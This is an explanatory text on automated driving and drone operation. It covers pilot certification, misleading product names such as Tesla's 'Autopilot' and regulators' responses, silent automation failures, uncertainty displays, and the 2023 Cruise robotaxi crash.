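Certificates for civil drone pilots vary widely in what pilots are tested on. The table compares the American certificate under Part 107 with those under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2019/947.

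| Certificate | Theory test | Automated modes and emergencies | Practical flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Part 107 | 60 questions, 70 percent to pass | Emergency procedures are a subject; automated flight modes are not listed as one | None |
| EU, basic | 40 questions online, 75 percent to pass | Automatic modes, manual override and lost-link settings are in the syllabus | None |
| EU, A2, for flying closer to people | 30 more questions | Mostly ways to reduce the risk to people on the ground | The pilot practises alone and declares that she has done so |
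| EU, standard scenarios, for some riskier flights | A further exam | Contingency and emergency procedures | She must show that she can handle impaired positioning and a simulated lost link |

The pilot inspecting a chimney ran into both problems in the last row, but an American pilot can get a certificate without ever having flown a drone, let alone one that has lost its position. Part 107 requires refresher training every two years, but it is online.

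A general exam could not teach a pilot everything, because whether the sticks work during a failsafe depends on the product and its settings. A pilot who changes drones therefore needs to practise again. Pilots at least learn from the European syllabus that lost-link settings exist and that they should look them up in the manual. A good exercise would be to check the return height, then switch off the controller in an empty field and watch what the aircraft does.

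Military crews get more practice at handing over control because they do it routinely. In the US Air Force, one crew near the runway typically launches a large drone over a direct radio link, then passes it to a second crew, who fly the mission by satellite. Crews rehearse lost links and other emergencies in simulators, using checklists. The pilot near Nogales, a contractor on a civil patrol, had not finished his handover training. But familiarity is also a risk, since staff in that operation had come to treat frozen consoles as normal.

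### Names as instruction

A driver who skips the manual may learn about the system only from its product name. IIHS researcher Teoh (2020) gave about 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems without telling them who made the cars. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with no more than 33 percent for each of the other four names. One of those four was Super Cruise, which is designed for hands-free driving, whereas Autopilot required hands on the wheel. Six percent thought they could nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others.

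Most of the people surveyed did not own such a car, and owners soon learn that Autopilot repeatedly prompts them to hold the wheel. The survey therefore shows what a name suggests to newcomers, which matters most on a first drive or in a borrowed car.

For a study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, Singer and Jenness (2020) introduced 90 people to the same system. They called it either "AutonoDrive", with a briefing that stressed its abilities, or "DriveAssist", with one that stressed its limits. People in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to overestimate what the system could do. Because the briefings differed along with the names, the result doesn't show how much the name alone contributed.

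Czupi and Shi (2025) had the same difficulty in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*. They showed short videos of displays for seven systems to 37 employees of Germany's road research institute, none of them from its automotive engineering division. One group saw descriptive names such as "Assisted Mode" and "Automated Mode", mostly with a reminder such as "Please supervise and correct". The other group saw names modelled on real products, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", without reminders. Both groups saw the same icons and colours.

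| Correct answers about | Descriptive names and reminders | Marketing-style names |
|---|---|---|
| The user's role | 73% | 50% |
| Who does which part of the driving | 68% | 53% |
| How the user may behave | 68% | 51% |
| Which activities are allowed | 53% | 44% (could be chance) |

The gap was especially wide for hands-free Level 2, where drivers most need to know that they are still in charge. When the researchers asked people to rank the names by level of automation, six of the 19 people given descriptive names got the order right, and none of the 18 given names like "Ultimate Pilot" did. The descriptive names did better, but most people still got their order wrong.

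More than half of the first group said they had relied on the reminders, so the names may account for only a small part of the result. The marketing-style names were also in English, a foreign language for the participants, though German carmakers do use English names. The experiment tested understanding right after each video, and participants neither drove nor returned for a later test. The two researchers planned a road study with the same displays, which should show whether the names affect what drivers do.

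### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began investigating Tesla's advertising in 2021. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on the company's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars had Level 2 assistance and could not drive themselves.

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. In December, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

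Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" plainly false and "Autopilot" ambiguous. The judge held that Tesla had used that ambiguity to mislead, because a reasonable person could conclude that the car did not need constant attention.

Tesla has long defended the name "Autopilot" by saying it refers to aircraft autopilots, which do much of the flying but still need a pilot. In a 2023 filing, it argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 without objecting, and that the state's advertising rules violated the company's right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). According to Petrow-Cohen's *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), Tesla also maintains that nobody could buy or use either product without seeing clear and repeated statements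 that the car was not autonomous.

The aircraft comparison is accurate, and pilots would understand it, but Teoh's survey suggests that many drivers don't. The argument about repeated statements is stronger, because it is hard to say that an owner who accepted several warnings was deceived. But those warnings go mainly to the buyer, while relatives and others who borrow the car also come across the name. Whether the DMV had tolerated the names for years matters to a court but doesn't affect what drivers believed.

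California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing by 17 February 2026 and so avoided the suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", in which "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving". On 13 February, however, it had signed a court complaint asking to have the decision reversed and to regain the right to use the old names. That suit appears to be still pending.

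In the complaint, Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that customers were confused. Electrek disputes this in *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, saying that a poll Tesla itself presented in the case found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, and partial confusion in a poll doesn't show that buyers would read while driving. Still, a third of buyers is a large group, so the confusion could matter even if only a few of them act on it.

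Tesla had more success in a private case, where a US appeals court in October 2026 threw out an order that had let California customers bring class actions over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The ruling leaves the DMV's decision in place.

### China's limits on advertising

California took more than four years to rule on two product names, while China acted within weeks of the Xiaomi crash in March 2025. In April, China's industry ministry told nearly 60 representatives of carmakers that they could no longer use "smart driving" or "autonomous driving" to advertise driver assistance, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025).

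A list of banned words is quick to enforce, but companies can invent new phrases that are just as misleading. The August 2025 proposal would address this by barring names and marketing that suggest drivers can treat assistance as self-driving. It would also stop companies from exaggerating performance in ways that tempt people to drive too fast, as China Daily's *China proposes tighter rules on marketing of assisted driving features* notes.

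The same text would require manufacturers to put safety information and directions for use in the phone app, in a prominent place on the car's screen and in the manual. If poor instructions contributed to a safety incident, the market regulator could investigate them as a defect and, if necessary, push for a recall. Caixin reports that China's mandatory standard for driver assistance also covers user instructions and training.

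Neither country requires companies to test how people understand a product's name before the product goes on sale. The German experiment used only 37 people and some short videos, and none of the participants could put "Premium Cruise", "Pilot Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot" in the right order among the seven systems. A carmaker could run the same test on a new name in an afternoon, preferably with people who have never seen the car.

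## Failures that a clear interface cannot show

An accurate product name, a short tutorial and a well-tested display all help a driver understand her car's modes. She can still crash even if she understands them, because the car may misread the road, and its display then shows the same error.

### Four failures and their remedies

The failures fall into four classes, according to what could have prevented the harm.

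| Failure | Example | What could prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the mode | A driver looks away at Level 2 because she thinks the car is at Level 3 | A better display or simpler mode logic |
| Too little time | The driver of the Xiaomi car took over but hit a barrier within seconds | An earlier request or a lower speed |
| Nobody responds | The driver has fainted | A fallback manoeuvre |
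| Silent failure | The car follows a seam of tar towards a barrier while rating its lane data as good | Better detection, a second independent system, or a different kind of system |

One accident can belong in several rows. At Tempe, the test car's perception failed while its operator was looking at her phone. Near Nogales, the drone's lost-link fallback failed because the crew had unknowingly cut off the fuel.

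Each remedy does little for the failures in other rows. A louder takeover request might wake a sleeping driver, but it gives no extra time to one who has two seconds to respond, and it cannot help in a silent failure, because the system makes no request.

A second system also has to fail at different times from the first. Suppose two sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if half of each sensor's errors come from glare that always blinds both, they miss about one in 2,000 together, so the second sensor only halves the risk. This is a reason to add radar, which doesn't depend on visible light, rather than another camera.

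### A simple model of harm

Two formulas separate the harm that a takeover display can prevent from the harm that it can't:

harm from handovers = requests × chance of no adequate response × chance that the fallback fails

harm from silent failures = their rate × chance that the supervisor misses them

A vehicle's automation can respond late, dangerously or not at all. At Level 2, the driver supervises it. At Level 3, the driver may be reading, so it is supervised mostly by another system, such as separate emergency braking.

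In an example with invented figures, a Level 3 car issues 1,000 takeover requests per million kilometres. Drivers respond inadequately to 2 percent of them, and the fallback then fails 1 percent of the time. The car also has one silent failure every two million kilometres, and its emergency braking misses 80 percent of these.

| Change to the car | Harmful events from handovers, per million km | From silent failures | Total |
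|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 × 2% × 1% = 0.2 | 0.5 × 80% = 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A perfect takeover display | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A fallback that fails a tenth as often | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| A second system that misses only 20% of silent failures | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Other figures could change which improvement helps most. But with any figures, a perfect takeover display leaves the harm from silent failures unchanged.

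A mode display can reduce that harm a little at Level 2, because a driver who knows she has to watch the road is more likely to see the error even though the display doesn't show it.

Engineers could also make the car more cautious, so that it detects half of its silent failures and issues requests for them. If this caused 500 false alarms per million kilometres and the other figures stayed the same, the total would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. But if the false alarms led drivers to finish their emails before responding, and inadequate responses doubled to 4 percent, the total would rise to 0.8. Better detection therefore helps only if drivers remain willing to respond.

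### How often drivers catch a silent failure

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and the car issued no takeover request. The drivers had about ten seconds from the first visible sign of the hazard to the collision. They did not take over at all in about one event in seven. They were less likely to succeed at night and when something initially hid the hazard.

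That result probably overstates how well drivers would cope in everyday use, where a commuter might meet her first silent failure after two years of faultless automated driving. The drivers tested had practised with a silent failure beforehand, and then met another about every five minutes. Similarly, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which the car steered towards a motorcycle in every automated trial.

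Drivers did worse in an older experiment summarised in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), where 75 percent of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. However, a car can detect that its automation has switched off, so the sound that Regulation 157 requires at deactivation would warn the driver in this case, but not when the automation makes an error that the car does not detect.

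Real crashes show the problem too. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead, and a separate function is meant to detect when conditions degrade the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla has since worked on an update to the detection function, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and asked Tesla for more data that July in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

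### Displays that show uncertainty

A car could show how reliable its automation currently is, not only that it is on. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested this in *Automation Transparency* with 34 people in a simulator. Half saw a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog thickened. Participants did a visual search task during a 20-minute motorway drive, until the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

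| Measure | With the gauge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s (difference could be chance) |
| Smallest time to collision, on average | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration, on average | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

People with the gauge kept a larger safety margin and swerved less sharply, though they were not significantly faster. They had already started to watch the road more closely as the fog thickened. The control group could see the same fog, but their attention and their trust in the car hardly changed. This suggests that people don't automatically connect bad weather with unreliable automation.

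People who had the gauge also reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear weather. Shortly before the handover request, they spent about 12 percent of the time looking at the gauge. Drivers can't watch the road while looking at it, so Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can notice in their peripheral vision.

Earlier simulator work found similar benefits. Kunze and colleagues report that in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013), a symbol of an uncertain face increased the time to collision. In another 2013 study, by Helldin and colleagues, drivers with a seven-bar gauge looked away from the road for longer but still took over faster. More detail may not suit everyone. In *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, showing the uncertainty of each function separately affected takeovers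 differently depending on driving experience.

A car can also show the information only when it matters. In an online simulation with 60 people, *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) tested an alert that signalled uncertainty before the takeover request. People felt better prepared and better understood the reason for the request, but switching away from a very distracting task remained difficult. These are ratings, so they don't show whether people would drive more safely.

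### Why the confidence has to be right

The heartbeat display in Kunze's study matched the fog exactly because the researchers controlled both. A real car has to estimate its own reliability. Its confidence is *well calibrated* if the software is right about 90 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence, and the same holds for every other confidence level.

An example with invented figures shows what happens when the estimate is wrong. A car makes ten perception errors, and a driver without a gauge misses 30 percent of them, or three. With a gauge, she watches closely when it shows low confidence and misses 10 percent of the errors that occur then, but she relaxes when it shows high confidence and misses 50 percent.

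| Errors that occur while the gauge reads low | Errors she misses |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 8 × 10% + 2 × 50% = 1.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 × 10% + 5 × 50% = 3.0 |
| 1 of 10 | 1 × 10% + 9 × 50% = 4.6 |

With these figures, the gauge helps only if it reads low during more than half of the errors. If it reads high during most of them, it is worse than no gauge, because she is more likely to be looking away when an error happens.

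A confidence gauge has to be well calibrated, but its reading also has to fall when an error is likely. If the software is right in 99.9 percent of scenes, a gauge that always reads 99.9 percent is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell which scenes the software is likely to get wrong.

In the Tesla crashes, the function that was supposed to detect poor visibility missed it or reacted too late, so a confidence display connected to that function would probably have shown high confidence until just before the crash. Confidence displays are most promising for conditions that the car can measure separately, such as fog, heavy rain or worn lane markings, and least reliable when the software confidently classifies a strange object as something harmless.

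### Views of what the car detects

A display can instead show what the car has detected and where it plans to go, and leave the driver to spot the error. Wang and colleagues projected this information onto the driver's view of the road ahead. Some drivers saw coloured boxes around detected objects, some saw the car's planned path, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. During a silent failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the path ran into the hazard, or both.

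| Display | Awareness of the situation | Trust in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | Higher than with no display | No significant change |
| Planned path only | No significant change | Higher, by about 16 points |
| Both | Lower than with boxes alone | Higher, by about 21 points |

The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers who reported greater awareness were more likely to succeed, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays worked indirectly, by raising awareness. That is plausible, but only 12 drivers used each display, and they rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended.

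The increase in trust is more worrying than reassuring. Drivers with the display trusted the car more than drivers without it, even though the car had failed repeatedly and its projected path had led towards hazards. A carmaker that judged the display by customers' trust would consider it a success.

Boxes have a more specific use, because a missing one can warn the driver that the car may not brake. The commuter approaching a stopped lorry had only 1.3 seconds to realise that her car wouldn't brake. If she sees the lorry and there is no box around it, she can brake at once instead of waiting to see whether the car does. But she has to see the lorry first, and a missing box is hard to notice on a busy display. A box doesn't guarantee that the car will brake either, because the planning software can still make a mistake.

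### Messages that give a reason

A "why" message gives the reason for a manoeuvre, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people short videos of simulated driving with correct and incorrect messages. The car drove identically and correctly each time.

| Message | Confidence in the driving, out of 10 | Share who would rely on the car |
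|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.16 | 37% |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.68 | 24% |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.84 | 16% |

An incorrect explanation therefore made people doubt good driving. Some of that doubt is sensible, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may predict the pedestrian's movements badly. But if drivers respond by taking over unnecessarily, the explanation could cause harm even when the car is driving well. The participants only rated videos, so the experiment doesn't show whether drivers would take over.

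Explaining the correct reasons for a car's actions may help. Kaufman and colleagues cite a simulator study by Koo and colleagues in which people drove most safely when messages described both what the car was doing and why, although they preferred to hear only the reason. In Kaufman's earlier work on teaching people to drive, too much information overwhelmed them.

These messages help least when the car fails silently. A car that overlooks a lorry doesn't brake for it, so there is no action to explain. If the car reacts to something it has misidentified, the message repeats the mistake, and the driver can detect it only by looking at the road.

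### The Cruise crash

A fallback manoeuvre can injure someone if it is based on wrong information about the scene. On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing a junction in San Francisco with nobody on board. In the next lane, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

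Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, and filed Exponent's analysis with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines that analysis with other evidence into a single timeline.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the woman |
| 0.3 s before | The robotaxi's software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
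| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 s after | It stops |
| 1.83 s after | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistance staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 s after | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s after | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal collision, but to pull over and clear the road after a side collision. The software located the impact from the positions of objects it had tracked just before. The car's body hid most of the woman from the laser sensors used for this. Only her raised leg remained in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision.

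The second error was in the robotaxi's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and could have stayed there, but because of the error it moved forward to look for it. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified her under the car. Without the wheel-speed mismatch, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

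Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The components worked as designed, but the design could not handle this situation. No display could have helped, because the car had no driver and moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone at the assistance centre had connected.

Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and that an ordinary driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points to data in the same analysis showing that braking immediately when she entered the lane would have prevented contact. She was then 21.5 feet away and the car was doing 18.4 mph, so it needed to brake at about 5.2 m/s² with no delay, or 6.9 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay. A car can brake that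 hard on a dry road, but such short delays leave almost no time to recognise a person tumbling off another car.

Exponent and Koopman agree about the dragging. Exponent said that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath. Waiting can cause problems, as it did when Waymo cars blocked emergency vehicles during the power cut, but it is the better choice after a collision because a blocked lane is usually less serious than driving over someone.

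Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company described the defect as a car trying to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise also admitted giving the regulator a false record about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

### What the inner workings could reveal

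Exponent reconstructed the robotaxi's decisions without model-level interpretability. Its engineers used sensor logs, videos, records of the tracked objects and the documented rules for responding to a collision, which were enough to explain why the car pulled over.

They were less suited to explaining why the learned software lost track of the woman. Interpretability methods might show, for instance, that a pedestrian detector relies heavily on people being upright. Engineers could then look for other scenes where it might fail for the same reason, such as a person lying in the road or a cyclist who has fallen. They could also check whether a fix had removed that reliance or had only taught the software to handle this one recording.

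Another possible use is a monitor that looks for unusual activity inside the software while the car drives. If it worked, it could turn some silent failures into takeover requests or early braking. Like a confidence gauge, it would have to react to most real errors without constant false alarms.

While the car is moving, a driver has little use for an explanation of its neural network's mistake. If she learned that the network had given too much weight to a patch of sky, she would still have to look up, see the hazard and brake. An instruction to brake would be more useful, but a car that could give it in time could usually brake by itself.

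### Is a good interface enough?

Regulators, researchers and safety groups draw different conclusions from this evidence. Some hold that clear conventions are enough if the car also monitors the driver and has a sound fallback. Regulation 157 largely follows this approach. In its favour, most people in takeover experiments make their first input within a few seconds, and the fallback covers many of those who don't. Drivers also need to learn only a symbol, a signal and a duty.

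This position is weakest on silent failures. The drivers in the Tesla crashes could have known which mode was on and still received no useful warning. Supporters can reply that Tesla's system is Level 2, whereas a Level 3 car has to stop for a stationary vehicle by itself. But a car can stop only for what it detects, and a Level 3 driver may not be watching when the car fails to detect a vehicle ahead.

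Others argue that users also need explanations or a measure of uncertainty. Kunze's experiment is the best evidence for this, because people with the uncertainty gauge prepared for trouble before the handover request and had over a second more to spare. However, that car did request a handover, and its gauge was accurate by design. In Wang's experiment, where the car gave no warning, richer displays did not significantly change how often people took over. There is therefore good evidence for using an uncertainty display in fog, but its value remains unproven for errors that the car cannot detect.

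A third position is that engineers should eliminate any handover to an unprepared person. Mütze's case against hands-free Level 2 lends some support to this position. A few drivers take much longer than most to take over, so some will always be too slow, and people in Wang's study missed one silent failure in seven even though they had reason to expect it. Such a car would have to reach a safe state by itself, and a person would take over only when ready.

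The Cruise crash is the most serious objection, because the car did not rely on a handover and dragged a woman along the road while trying to reach a safe state by itself. Koopman believes that Cruise probably removed its safety drivers too early, and that one could have prevented the dragging. But a safety driver is a trained employee who is supposed to watch the road throughout, so his view doesn't support handing control to a commuter who is reading. The crash does show that a company that removes the person has to prove much more about its detection and fallback.

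Much of the dispute depends on how often silent failures occur and how many of them supervisors catch. Crash reports can't provide either number, and even the crashes are hard to count. NHTSA found that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented uniform identification of crashes that happened with the system engaged, and may have led to under-reporting. Carmakers could start by checking the recording each time a driver suddenly brakes or steers with the automation on, to see whether the software had missed something.
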